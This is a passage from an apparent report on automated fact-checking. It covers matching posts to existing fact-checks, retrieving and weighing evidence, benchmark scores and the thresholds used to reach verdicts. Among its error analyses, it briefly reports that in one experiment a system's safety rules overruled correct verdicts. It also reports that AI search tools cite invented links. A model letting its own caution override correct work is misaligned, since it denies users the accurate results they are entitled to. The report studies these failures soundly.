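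More than 40 organisations in over 30 countries have used Full Fact's tools, Nyariki reports, including Nigerian fact-checkers during the 2023 presidential election. The best sign of the tools' value is that, as Dudfield told Computing, Full Fact's models had found the claims behind a quarter of the fact-checks Africa Check published, although its staff might have found some of those claims anyway. In November 2025 Full Fact began inviting American newsrooms, from local teams to national networks, to test the tools before the 2026 midterm elections, with subsidised licences and short training sessions. The invitation shows that the tools were ready for American newsrooms, but not that they helped during the campaign. Google had withdrawn its support for Full Fact's AI work shortly before the invitation, after giving more than £1 million the previous year.

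### Who picks from the list

Monitoring, transcription and ranking pass the four-question test if the desk regularly reads a sample of the sentences the software rejects and keeps other ways of hearing about claims. A fact-checker can confirm the wording through a link to the clip, and an editor can return to a rejected sentence if the desk keeps its transcripts.

An editor should still choose which claims on the list to check. Of the 180 good claims in the example, a small desk might have time for three. The editor has to weigh the harm each could do against the days it would take to check, and consider whether last week's fact-checks all fell on the same party. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga note that worthiness depends on the audience and changes as a story develops, so a claim about a local hospital may be the most important one of the day for a regional paper and of no interest to a national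 one. Two competent editors could choose differently without either being wrong, so there is no agreed answer for measuring a program's error rate. A party that feels singled out will also want to know why the desk chose its claim, and a high score cannot settle that complaint, because the desk set the criteria behind the score.

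## Matching new posts to existing fact-checks

Once an editor has picked a claim, the easiest way to check it is to find an existing fact-check. Nakov and colleagues mention one false claim that Donald Trump made more than 80 times. *Lost in translation* (2023), an analysis of more than 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages, found that a third of the claims checked more than once appeared in several languages. A reporter who can find an old fact-check in seconds can also use it to confront a politician during a live event, when there is no time for new research.

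Simple copies are easy to find, but most repeats are paraphrases, and software has to recognise the claim without the original words.

### What counts as a match

Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) defines two claims as matching if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that in no possible situation is one true and the other false. For example, "Households have more to spend, even after inflation" matches George Osborne's claim about disposable income if both refer to the same country and period.

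A fact-check can sometimes settle a new post even when only one of the two claims implies the other. If inflation is exactly 2.9 per cent, it is also about 3 per cent, so a fact-check that confirms the exact figure also confirms the rounded one. But a fact-check that refutes "exactly 2.9 per cent" doesn't settle whether inflation is about 3 per cent, because the real figure could be 3.1.

Similarity in meaning is a poor test of whether two claims match under this definition. Full Fact gives the example of "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" and the same sentence about Emmanuel Macron. The sentences are almost identical, but either could be true while the other is false.

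### From a database to a decision

A matching system starts with a database of fact-checks, each usually summarised as a one-sentence claim with a verdict, a date and a link. A post can be worded very differently from the claim it repeats. In an example from *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), a German user wrote that voters accept foreign administration by taking part in elections, and that a turnout below 50 per cent would make the "occupier statute" invalid. The matching fact-check addresses the claim "Germany is an occupied country."

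BM25, a standard word-based search method, scores a stored claim by the words it shares with the post. It gives more weight to rare words and lowers the scores of long texts. The method is fast and works well for unusual names, but it would struggle to match the German post to the fact-checked claim because they have no important words in common.

The next method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A model produces these lists and is trained to give similar ones to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The system can compute the lists for the whole database in advance, so for each new post it only has to compute one list and run a quick comparison.

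A re-ranker then processes the post together with each of the best candidates, often 50 of them, and improves their order. Doing this for the whole database would take too long. TIFIN India, one of the teams in Peng and colleagues' contest, translated everything into English, retrieved 50 candidates with embeddings, had an LLM re-rank them, and merged the top ten from both rankings. Full Fact's matcher, which Corney (2022) describes in *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims*, feeds BM25, embeddings and the names in each sentence into a small neural network that estimates the probability of a match.

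Finally, an LLM or a person has to decide whether the old verdict covers the new claim.

### How well the search works

The contest measured success@10, the share of posts with at least one correct fact-check in the top ten results. The best of the 31 teams scored 0.96 when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 0.86 when they could be in different languages. BM25, run on English translations, scored 0.81 and 0.60, so comparing meanings helped most across languages. Another team, RACAI, kept the original languages and skipped re-ranking, and did about as well as TIFIN India.

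The scores for single languages are hard to compare because the databases differed in size. The winner got 1.00 for Malay and 0.99 for Thai, where it had fewer than 700 fact-checked claims to search, and 0.92 for English, where it had about 145,000. A small database is easy to search but less likely to contain the fact-check a journalist needs. In the cross-lingual test, about 44 per cent of the pairs linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check, so the score of 0.86 is weak evidence of how well a system would find a Turkish fact-check for a Polish post.

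Every post in the test also had a matching fact-check, which is far from true of ordinary posts. New claims are harder to match, too. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, mean average precision, which gives more credit the higher the right fact-check is ranked. The best embedding model it tested scored about 0.97 on tweets from a standard test but 0.64 on newer, longer claims from Meedan, a non-profit that helps fact-checkers run tiplines on WhatsApp. Small edits can also lower scores. One older model's score on tweets fell by 35 points out of 100 when the researchers put the text into capitals. Having an LLM rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search raised a small model's score on the Meedan claims from 0.53 to 0.58.

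Deciding which retrieved fact-checks match a post is a separate task from retrieving them. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, had people label 16,000 pairs of posts and retrieved fact-checks, and only 16 per cent of the pairs were relevant. The best of seven LLMs reached a macro-F1 a little above 0.80. In a sample of 420 errors, about 65 per cent came from treating two claims as a match because they were on the same topic, such as vaccines. The human labellers' agreement with each other was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the models' errors may be matters of opinion.

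A follow-up with newer models, *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), reports a best macro-F1 of 0.85 within a language and 0.78 across languages. Its models were fairly small and openly available, so the scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. The paper also found that embedding searches return some fact-checks far too often, whatever the post says. A fact-checking desk can look for this by counting how often its search returns each fact-check.

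*FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims in research papers, reports a matching precision of 96.4 per cent and a recall of 94.1 per cent in an audit of 600 pairs. The software splits compound statements before matching them, and it does not match a result that holds only under narrow conditions to a broader claim if the missing conditions could change whether the claim is true. Social media posts often leave such conditions out, so they are probably harder to match.

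### Near misses

A match is most dangerous when the new post differs from the fact-checked claim in a single detail, such as the date. When Full Fact wrote about the claim "Inflation is 2.5%" in 2021, the claim had been true in Britain in only five months of the previous ten years, so most old verdicts on it would be wrong for those five months. Two sentences that differ only in the year usually have very similar embeddings.

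Two claims can have the same wording but refer to different countries. If an Australian minister says that real household disposable income is rising, Channel 4's verdict on the same claim by Osborne is irrelevant. The system has to store the speaker, place and date with every claim and work them out for the new post, which may not mention any of them.

A claim can also become true after a fact-checker has rated it false. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, Full Fact puts a notice on archived articles warning that the information may be out of date. Software that stores only the claim and the verdict will miss the notice.

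Whether a post is satire depends on its context rather than its wording. A made-up quotation posted as a joke on a parody account becomes a falsehood when a screenshot cuts off the account's name. The AI note writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) is therefore instructed to look for signs of parody in the author's profile and in the replies.

Matching systems can also mislabel posts that deny a false claim. Suppose a fact-checker has rated "5G masts spread Covid" false, and a user writes "5G masts do not spread Covid." A search should return that fact-check, because it settles the question. But a system that also copies the fact-check's rating onto the post will mark a true statement as false.

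An LLM can look for these differences if its instructions list them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a prompt for reaching verdicts from evidence that instructs the model to check whether both texts refer to the same thing, and to check the speaker, the statement and the time separately. The prompt also includes a warning that a figure from a different year is not enough to disprove a claim about the current year. A matcher could use the same checks and send the pair to a person whenever the post doesn't give enough information to complete one of them.

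### Suggesting a match or applying a label

In 2021, Full Fact compared 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences a day and found between zero and ten true matches, according to its slides, *Bad information ruins lives* (2021). Suppose that on a day with ten true matches, the software catches them all but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other sentences. That adds about 100 false matches, so its precision is 9 per cent. The software is still useful to a fact-checker, who can read all 110 suggestions in about 18 minutes at ten seconds each. Full Fact's staff get the matches in a daily digest. If the same software applied labels by itself, it would wrongly label about 100 sentences that day.

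When a WhatsApp user sends Meedan's tipline a message that matches a published fact-check, the tipline can reply with that fact-check automatically. A bad match reaches only the person who asked, who can often see that the article is about something else.

Social platforms have gone further. In *Combatting Misinformation on Instagram* (2019), Facebook announced that it would use image matching to find further copies of posts rated false or partly false and label them automatically worldwide. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, which describes the programme outside the United States as of April 2025, the company adds notices to content that is "the same or almost exactly the same" as a post that fact-checkers have rated. It generally leaves similar claims alone, because a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true.

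That restriction is sensible given the near misses above, but it lets many repeats through. Columbia Journalism Review's *Five days of Facebook fact checking* reports 23 instances of a meme about the murder of a Black teenager in Chicago. The Associated Press had published a fact-check of the claim, but Facebook's software failed to recognise other versions of the meme. Even an exact image match can flag the wrong post, since someone may repost a fake photograph to warn their friends about it.

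Besides labeling a near-identical copy, Meta may show it to fewer people, as it does with the original. It also restricts accounts that repeatedly share content rated false or altered. These accounts can lose the ability to advertise or earn money.

If a platform automatically labels 50,000 posts with a precision of 97 per cent, slightly higher than in the *FactReview* audit, it will label 1,500 of them wrongly. For each of these, the person who posted it has to notice the label and contest it. Checking every match by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take one person about 417 hours.

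A faster check is possible if the errors cluster around certain fact-checks. Suppose the 50,000 labels come from 200 fact-checks, an average of 250 posts each. Reviewing ten matches for each fact-check takes about 17 hours. That would expose a fact-check that is outdated, or one so vaguely worded that most of its matches are wrong, but would miss most errors scattered thinly across all 200.

Neither kind of review will catch a mistake in the original verdict if reviewers check only whether the post makes the claim that was fact-checked. Even with perfect matching, one wrong verdict puts a wrong label on 250 posts in this example, and on thousands if the claim is popular. If the platform records which fact-check each label came from, software can remove all the affected labels at once when the fact-checker corrects the article.

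A fact-checking desk can safely leave the search to software, and a platform can reasonably label exact copies automatically if it checks a sample of the labels and can withdraw them. For paraphrases, a person should decide whether the old verdict still applies. That takes seconds when the claim is unchanged. If the claim has changed, the old article is still a good starting point for a new fact-check.

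### The supply of fact-checks

Matching can only find fact-checks that already exist, and fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) describes an attempt to select a balanced sample of 1,000 posts from a large collection linked to fact-checks. The sample ended up with 880 false posts, 55 true ones and 65 that were unverifiable. A true claim will usually have no match, and neither will a new false one, so a system must never treat the lack of a match as a sign that a claim is probably true or probably false.

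The database also needs upkeep. Ryan counts active fact-checking projects in 70 languages, but when a project closes, its old verdicts stay online with nobody to update them. *Lost in translation* points out that fact-checkers also have no central repository like those for child abuse imagery and extremist content.

ClaimReview is the nearest thing to a shared catalogue of fact-checks. It is code that fact-checkers add to their articles so that software can read the claim and the verdict without interpreting the text. Poynter (2025) reports that fact-checkers have tagged more than 250,000 articles with it over about ten years. Google used ClaimReview to highlight fact-checks in its search results, and estimated in 2019 that people saw these highlights about 4 billion times a year.

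On 12 June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would stop supporting ClaimReview in Search, along with six other kinds of markup. It said these kinds of markup were not commonly used and no longer added much for users. A spokesperson told the IFCN that the change affected a very small percentage of results and that tests had shown no effect on traffic. Fact-checkers replied that their work would now look like any other search result. Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish organisation Maldita complained that Google had neither consulted nor warned them.

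ClaimReview is still available. The code is open, other search engines can use it, and some fact-checkers use it to provide information to chatbots. Google has a Fact Check Tools API that lets other programs search fact-checks. But small organisations now have less reason to spend time on tagging, because the most visible reward is gone.

Full Fact believes that readers are already worse off. In *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025), it gives the example of a London rally whose organiser wrongly claimed that police had estimated the crowd at three million, when the police estimate was between 110,000 and 150,000. Google's summary of Full Fact's article used a passage from deep in the text and made the rally seem to be about the Iraq war. In a small survey of its recent fact-checks, Full Fact found that 10 to 15 per cent of searches showed text suggesting the opposite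 of its conclusion. It published no comparable figure from before the change, so the survey cannot show that dropping ClaimReview caused the problem. But the results do show what can happen when software has to guess which sentence in an article is the claim and which is the verdict, and a matching system that reads untagged articles has to make the same guess.

Research on matching also depends on ClaimReview markup. Peng and colleagues' test data link posts to fact-checks through ClaimReview and through the warnings that Facebook and Instagram put on posts that fact-checkers had rated. In 2025 Google stopped displaying ClaimReview in its search results and Meta ended the American programme that produced the warnings, so researchers may find it harder to collect new test examples.

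## Gathering and weighing evidence

If no existing fact-check covers a claim, somebody has to find the relevant documents, figures and people, then judge how much weight each deserves. Either step can fail on its own. The search can miss the decisive document, however careful the reader is, or the reader can have the document and misunderstand it, which more searching won't fix.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) discuss the claim "90% of rural women and 55% of all women are illiterate in Morocco" in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, a study of how professionals refute false claims. It looks as if official statistics could settle this claim quickly.

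### From a claim to a set of sources

A system starts by breaking the claim into questions. What share of Moroccan women can't read, and what share in the countryside? Which year and age group do the figures cover? Where did the speaker get them? The last question is easy to leave out because the claim doesn't include a source.

The system then turns each question into searches. Good searches use the words an official table would use, such as "female literacy rate, rural", and some should be in French and Arabic, the languages in which Moroccan agencies publish. The system should also look for evidence that supports the claim.

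Next the system fetches the pages, extracts their text and cuts it into short passages. It ranks these with the same word-based and meaning-based methods that claim matching uses, and gives the best ones to a language model. These steps can also lose information, since a passage may contain the figure for rural women without the footnote specifying which ages it covers.

Software can filter evidence for relevance fairly easily by comparing a passage with the question and checking its date. Credibility is harder to filter for, because a list of trusted sites helps but can't show whether a survey reached enough rural households. The system should also report which questions it could not answer, for instance because it found no rural figure for the same year as the national one.

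LLM agents, which choose their own next step, run this procedure as a loop. In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, an early example, Quelle and Bovet (2023) let GPT-4 write a Google query, read ten results and decide whether to answer or search again, for up to three rounds. It saw only titles and short extracts, because whole web pages gave it too much text to handle. Newer agents open the pages and use each answer to write the next query. An agent that finds the Moroccan figure in a report can look up who wrote the report, then what they measured.

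### AVeriTeC and its successors

AVeriTeC is a widely used test of whether a system can find evidence about real claims. The original dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from the web and chose a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A system must return evidence as well as a verdict, and a correct verdict earns nothing if the evidence falls short. Evidence is scored by recall, which here means the share of the annotators' facts that the system's evidence also supports.

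The 2025 AVeriTeC contest required evidence recall above 0.5 and allowed only open models running on a single graphics card, with about a minute per claim. The best of seven systems scored 33 per cent, according to *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025). It scored 40 per cent on claims about events and 17 per cent on claims about numbers, the kind that claim-finding software tends to pick out. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a best score of 63 per cent a year earlier, but the organisers used a cruder method to compare evidence that year, so the drop doesn't mean that systems got worse.

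The 2026 successor uses claims that combine text and images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a best score of 55 per cent in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, against 11 per cent for the organisers' baseline. The top three teams used commercial models from Google and OpenAI. The pass mark for evidence was 0.3, lower than in 2025. A system that found two of the annotators' four pieces of evidence would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026. On average, the winner found little more than half of the annotators' evidence (a recall of 0.54).

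Both contests also gave the systems a lot of help. The organisers collected a store of web pages for teams to search, partly by using queries based on the annotators' answers, and added the annotators' own sources. Akhtar and colleagues show how much this help matters, using a sample of 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them. Questions written by a machine raised that to 9, and questions written by people to 16. The organisers' full set of queries, including those based on the answers, reached 19, but a newsroom with a new claim has no answers to search with. The sample is small and the machine's questions date from 2023, but the gap between 9 and 16 suggests that much of the skill in research is knowing what to ask.

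The scores can also be too harsh, because a system may find evidence that differs from the annotators' but is just as good. People who rated a sample of the evidence from 2025 considered 79 per cent of it mostly or very relevant, although 41 per cent of it covered little or none of what the annotators had used.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested finding evidence and judging it separately. They gave a small open model 100 AVeriTeC claims, first with the annotators' answers and then with thousands of archived web pages to search. Its accuracy fell from 65 to 36 per cent. The annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims. The archive held all of the cited pages for only 39 of these, and a single search gave the model all of them for only 6. A search agent that made about ten times as many calls to the model reached 42 per cent, a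 gain that could be due to chance. The best current models should do better than this one, which has 9 billion parameters and runs on a local machine, but they would also be limited by the pages missing from the archive.

### The document or the article about it

A primary source is the original evidence, such as a court judgment, a statistical table, a recording of a speech or the person quoted. A secondary source reports on that evidence. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) found in their interviews for *Show Me the Work* that fact-checkers want primary sources. Automated systems, however, tend to rely on news articles, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks.

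This is partly because search engines look for relevance. A news story about Moroccan literacy repeats the words of the claim in its first sentence, while the census table has column headings and a code for each province. Primary sources are also harder for software to read, because they may be scanned PDFs, spreadsheets or videos, or sit behind a login. In the 2025 AVeriTeC store, the organisers' software extracted usable text from only 593 of the 1,019 addresses collected for an average claim. The winners of the 2026 contest went back with a tool that operates a real web browser and got 24 per cent more text about the written part of the claims.

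The evidence on commercial search tools is more mixed. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Among the 25 sites they cited most, government sites received 33 per cent of the citations and Wikipedia 15 per cent, and there were hardly any news outlets. However, about two fifths of the government citations went to PubMed Central, an American government archive of research papers written mostly by outside scientists. The audit also used general questions about politics, health and the environment rather than claims to check.

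A secondary source can still lead to the primary one. If an article attributes a figure to the national statistics office, an agent can follow the link and compare the two, since the article may have rounded the number or dropped a qualifier such as "aged 15 and over". Primary sources can also be wrong. A lawsuit is excellent evidence of what the plaintiff alleges but poor evidence that it happened, and a ministry's figures on its own performance need checking.

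### When the answer is already in the evidence

Researchers usually take test claims from published fact-checks. If a system searches the open web for such a claim, it may find the fact-check itself and copy the verdict, a problem called leakage. For example, a search for George Osborne's sentence about disposable income could return Vlachos and Riedel's paper, which includes Channel 4's verdict.

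A newsroom can use a good fact-check that already exists, and claim matching is meant to find one. But if fact-checks of the test claims leak into a system's evidence, its score measures how well it copies their verdicts, which doesn't show how well it would check a new claim. Glockner and colleagues reviewed 16 datasets and found none that combined real misinformation with evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks. They also found that models trained on one large dataset relied on leaked evidence.

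In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to assign PolitiFact's six labels to thousands of claims. Standard models working from memory had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, including the verdicts, the best model reached 0.90. They conclude that models need carefully chosen sources. That is right for repeated claims, but the score of 0.90 is a very poor guide to how the same model would handle a claim that nobody has checked, because the evidence included the verdict.

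The AVeriTeC contests guard against leaks by accepting only pages published before the claim, and the 2026 organisers also removed fact-checking sites. Neither rule stops a model from drawing on its training data. Only 22 of the 352 test claims in 2026 were newer than the winning model's training data. The winner did better on those (16 out of 22, or 73 per cent) than on the older ones (53 per cent), so memorisation doesn't seem to explain its success, though 22 claims are too few to be sure.

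*From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes software that extracts evidence from old fact-checks by following the sources they cite. A system could then apply that evidence, such as a court record or table, to a new version of the claim and reach its own conclusion rather than copy the old verdict.

Circular sourcing is a related problem. Suppose a newspaper prints the Moroccan figure, a charity cites the newspaper, and an encyclopedia cites the charity. A system that counts pages will find three confirmations of one unsupported number. It should trace the figure on each page to its origin and count the origins. That is feasible when the pages link to each other, but many articles give a figure without saying where it came from.

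### Pages that machines wrote

An AI-written page can complete such a circle without anyone intending it. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions to each of the four search tools and collected 26,266 different sources from the answers. They extracted text from 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which flagged 3,056 sources, or 16 per cent. The share was 28 per cent for Copilot, 15 for Gemini, 9 for Perplexity and 7 for ChatGPT.

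The true share may be higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion in the audit, the true share would be about 23 per cent. The audit covered only English questions relevant to the United States, and it didn't test whether the flagged pages were accurate. Some may be sound work by people who used AI to improve their English.

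Many of these pages are a problem for fact-checkers mainly because nobody did any reporting for them. A page that a model composed from other pages adds no new evidence and may add mistakes. Some of the citations used another machine's answers as sources, including 28 flagged pages from factually.co, a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits on its homepage that it isn't perfect.

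About 97 per cent of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. Restricting an agent to well-known sites would therefore remove most of the flagged pages, but it would also exclude sources such as the small-town council minutes that settle a local claim. A desk could let the agent search everywhere and require a person to approve any unfamiliar site before it is used as evidence.

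### Citations that don't hold up

Allaham and Diakopoulos mention earlier audits that found invented links and inaccurate citations in AI search tools' answers. In their own audit, about 9 per cent of all answers, and nearly 12 per cent of answers to health questions, had no citations. Software can catch the crudest errors by opening every link and searching the page for the quoted words.

It is harder to catch a model misreading a real page. In the easy half of Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, which also included claims about Wikipedia articles, 228 claims had reference evidence. The system gave the wrong verdict on 56 of them even though the model had all of that evidence. In some of these cases the system's safety rules overruled a correct verdict, and in others the model did not draw an inference that the annotators accepted.

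Another error involved the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". Eight of the ten models compared produced similar contradictions. An editor who read only the verdict and glanced at the link would have seen a genuine, relevant source attached to the wrong answer.

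### Evidence that no search returns

Many false claims have nothing online that contradicts them. Glockner and colleagues examined 100 claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had refuted and set aside 25 that depended on things like doctored images. Fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted only 20 of the other 75. They had needed to know where the claim came from in 49 of the 75 cases.

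Before fact-checkers examined the claim "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine", no credible source had any reason to publish a denial. The fact-checkers refuted it by working out the reasoning behind it, which wrongly assumed that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

The Moroccan claim is similar. A machine can retrieve literacy tables, their definitions and the dates of the surveys. But the fact-checkers found no statistics that matched the claim closely enough to settle it, so a machine that stopped there should have answered "not enough evidence". The fact-checkers then established that the claim relied on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. A good agent might find that document too, but its contents wouldn't show that the speaker had used it. Someone would have to ask, unless the speaker had named the source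 somewhere online.

Fact-checkers often consult experts, as they had for 30 per cent of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test. Software can draft the email to a ministry or a professor, but it can't retrieve an answer that nobody has given yet. An official may also say more by telephone to a reporter they know, and a reporter can press them when they avoid the question.

Language creates other gaps. Quelle and Bovet found that their models, now three years old, did much better on non-English claims after translation into English. Translation helps with understanding the claim, but it can also steer the search towards English pages, when the evidence on a Polish mayor's spending, for example, is probably in a Polish budget document. If the claim is in a recording, the transcript may be wrong before the search even starts. Fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues complained that tools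 struggled with African accents.

Machines are also bad at detecting when there isn't enough evidence. No system in the 2025 contest scored above 10 per cent on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", and the 2026 winner got no such claims right, though there were only about 20. Pavlíček and colleagues' results suggest a reason. On 65 Wikipedia claims without enough evidence, their system was right 49 times when it searched a tiny collection that often held nothing on the subject, but only 14 times when it searched all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors in the full search were firm verdicts of true or false. The larger collection always had something on the topic, and the model treated related text as proof.

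### Opening every source

Checking what an agent has found takes little time. In the 2026 audit, answers with citations had about nine each. At two minutes per source, a fact-checker needs about 18 minutes to open all nine, confirm that the agent reported each passage accurately, and see who published it. A typical fact-check takes about a day, so a desk can save hours by delegating the search, as long as someone opens each source.

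In those 18 minutes, the desk learns nothing about the tenth source, which the agent missed. It can estimate how often the agent misses sources by running it on the desk's own old fact-checks, after blocking the published articles and anything dated after the claims. Suppose 30 old articles relied on 150 important sources and the agent finds 105 of them, a recall of 70 per cent. The 45 misses are worth sorting by cause. If 10 came from poor queries and 15 were behind logins or in badly scanned files, better software may recover them. If the other 20 were phone calls and emails, the desk knows roughly how much reporting it still has to do itself.

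Judging a source's credibility is harder to delegate than finding it, because the fact-checker may have to read a survey's methodology, find out who paid for it, or discover that two apparently independent reports used the same data. An agent can collect the material for that judgement and point out disagreements between sources. When it reports that it found nothing, a person should check which searches it ran, in which languages, and which pages it failed to open before deciding whether to conclude that the evidence doesn't exist or to phone sources.

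## Reaching a verdict and writing it up

After searching for evidence on George Osborne's claim about household incomes, an agent may have a statistical release, a press notice and a dozen news articles that don't all agree. The system has to reach one verdict from them and then write it up for people to read.

### From many documents to one label

In many systems, a language model first compares each document with the claim and classifies it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. An article reporting that real incomes grew in 2012 supports Osborne's claim, one reporting a fall over the latest two quarters contradicts it, and one about house prices does neither.

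The system then combines these judgements. Suppose three of eight articles support the claim. The claim fails under a majority vote but passes if support from a quarter of the articles is enough. If the rule requires three quarters, even five supporting articles would be too few. Choosing the threshold is an editorial decision, because a low threshold accepts more true claims but also more false ones.

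Voting also counts each copy of the same report as a separate vote. Other systems give all the passages to a single LLM to weigh. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes one that also has the model rate its confidence on a scale. The system's errors often involved noisy data or ambiguous fact-checks, and its makers advise using it only under human supervision.

A system can also abstain. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 claims right, and 12 of its 20 errors are among the 30 claims it is least confident about. If it abstains on those 30, its error rate falls from 20 to 11 per cent, but it withholds 18 correct verdicts. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of claims left unanswered. *RealFactBench*, a test of 6,000 claims, measures this share as the "Unknown Rate".

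The reliability of a verdict also depends on what share of the incoming claims are true. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored 2,159 PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were. With a cut-off score of 0.86, it recognised 92 per cent of the false or mostly false claims but only 52 per cent of the true or mostly true ones. About nine in ten of the claims were false, so a verdict of "false" was right about 95 per cent of the time and a verdict of "true" only 41 per cent.

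Those percentages would change on social media. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to verify. Of the 19,042 posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51 per cent to be true. If half of incoming claims were true and GPT-5.4 mini recognised true and false claims at the same rates as before, only 66 per cent of the claims it labelled false would be false.

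### Claims less than a day old

Most tests of automated fact-checking use claims that fact-checkers settled long ago. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their system, RealTiCheck, on recent claims. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses LLMs for narrowly defined language tasks, and determines whether the evidence supports the claim.

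On standard test sets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1 improved by 5.9 per cent when the system used only mainstream news, 14.7 per cent when it used only relevant documents, and 19.1 per cent when it applied both filters. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, so the filters seem to remove mostly different bad evidence. A filter for mainstream news would also exclude the statistics office's tables, which matters more for a claim about incomes than for one about an explosion last night.

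Majority voting often did worse than a well-chosen threshold. One likely reason is that many articles on a subject never mention the particular claim, so only a minority may explicitly support it even when it is true.

The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all published within the previous 24 hours. They compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with the professionals', based on the evidence available at the time. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the system's precision on "supported" verdicts was 0.88. With a threshold of 25 per cent, its F1 for that label was 0.83. On claims where the professionals were unanimous, the F1 was 0.87.

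At a precision of 0.88, about 12 of every 100 claims the system labels "supported" are ones that professionals did not consider supported. A newsroom that published 20 such verdicts a day would wrongly endorse about 17 claims a week. About seven verdicts would be right for every wrong one, so publishing them all without review makes sense only if a wrong endorsement does less than about seven times as much harm as a right one does good. A fact-checker's endorsement of a false rumour about a shooting could easily do more harm than that.

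The figure is also imprecise. If 60 of the 174 claims had passed the threshold, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 77 to 94 per cent. The figure applies only to the "supported" label. "Not supported" covers both false claims and claims that nobody has confirmed yet, so a newsroom that published all of these as "false" would introduce errors.

At the lower threshold, an F1 of 0.83 guarantees only that precision and recall are each at least 0.71, so as many as 29 in 100 "supported" verdicts could be wrong. Arya and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for high precision in routine work and for high recall during high-stakes events. Favoring recall is reasonable if editors will review the results, but if the system publishes by itself, high-stakes events are the worst time to accept more wrong verdicts.

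### Stronger models

The best models are now good enough that the evidence they receive can matter more than their reasoning. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced, on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims under three conditions. It got 55 right (87 per cent) with the annotators' evidence and 51 (81 per cent) with no evidence. With passages from a simple word-matching search it got only 24 (38 per cent), which rose to 30 when it could search again if unsure.

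The score without evidence is mostly a reason to doubt the test, since the model may have memorised these old fact-checks in training, and the wording of a claim can also hint at its label. A newsroom could not publish such a verdict anyway, because it would have no sources to show. The drop to 38 per cent is more relevant to real work, since poor search results can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Some of the errors may have been sensible, if the model answered "not enough evidence" because the passages were inadequate. With better searching, a small model can do well. *ClaimCheck* reports 76 per cent accuracy on AVeriTeC for a system that runs a 4-billion-parameter model on live web results, summarises them and searches again if necessary.

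Cheap models can label far too many true claims false. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested commercial models with reasoning switched off or set low. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of true and false claims judged correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.62 and 0.63, and labelled 68 to 70 per cent of the true claims false. A platform that wanted millions of verdicts would be tempted to use such models because they are cheap.

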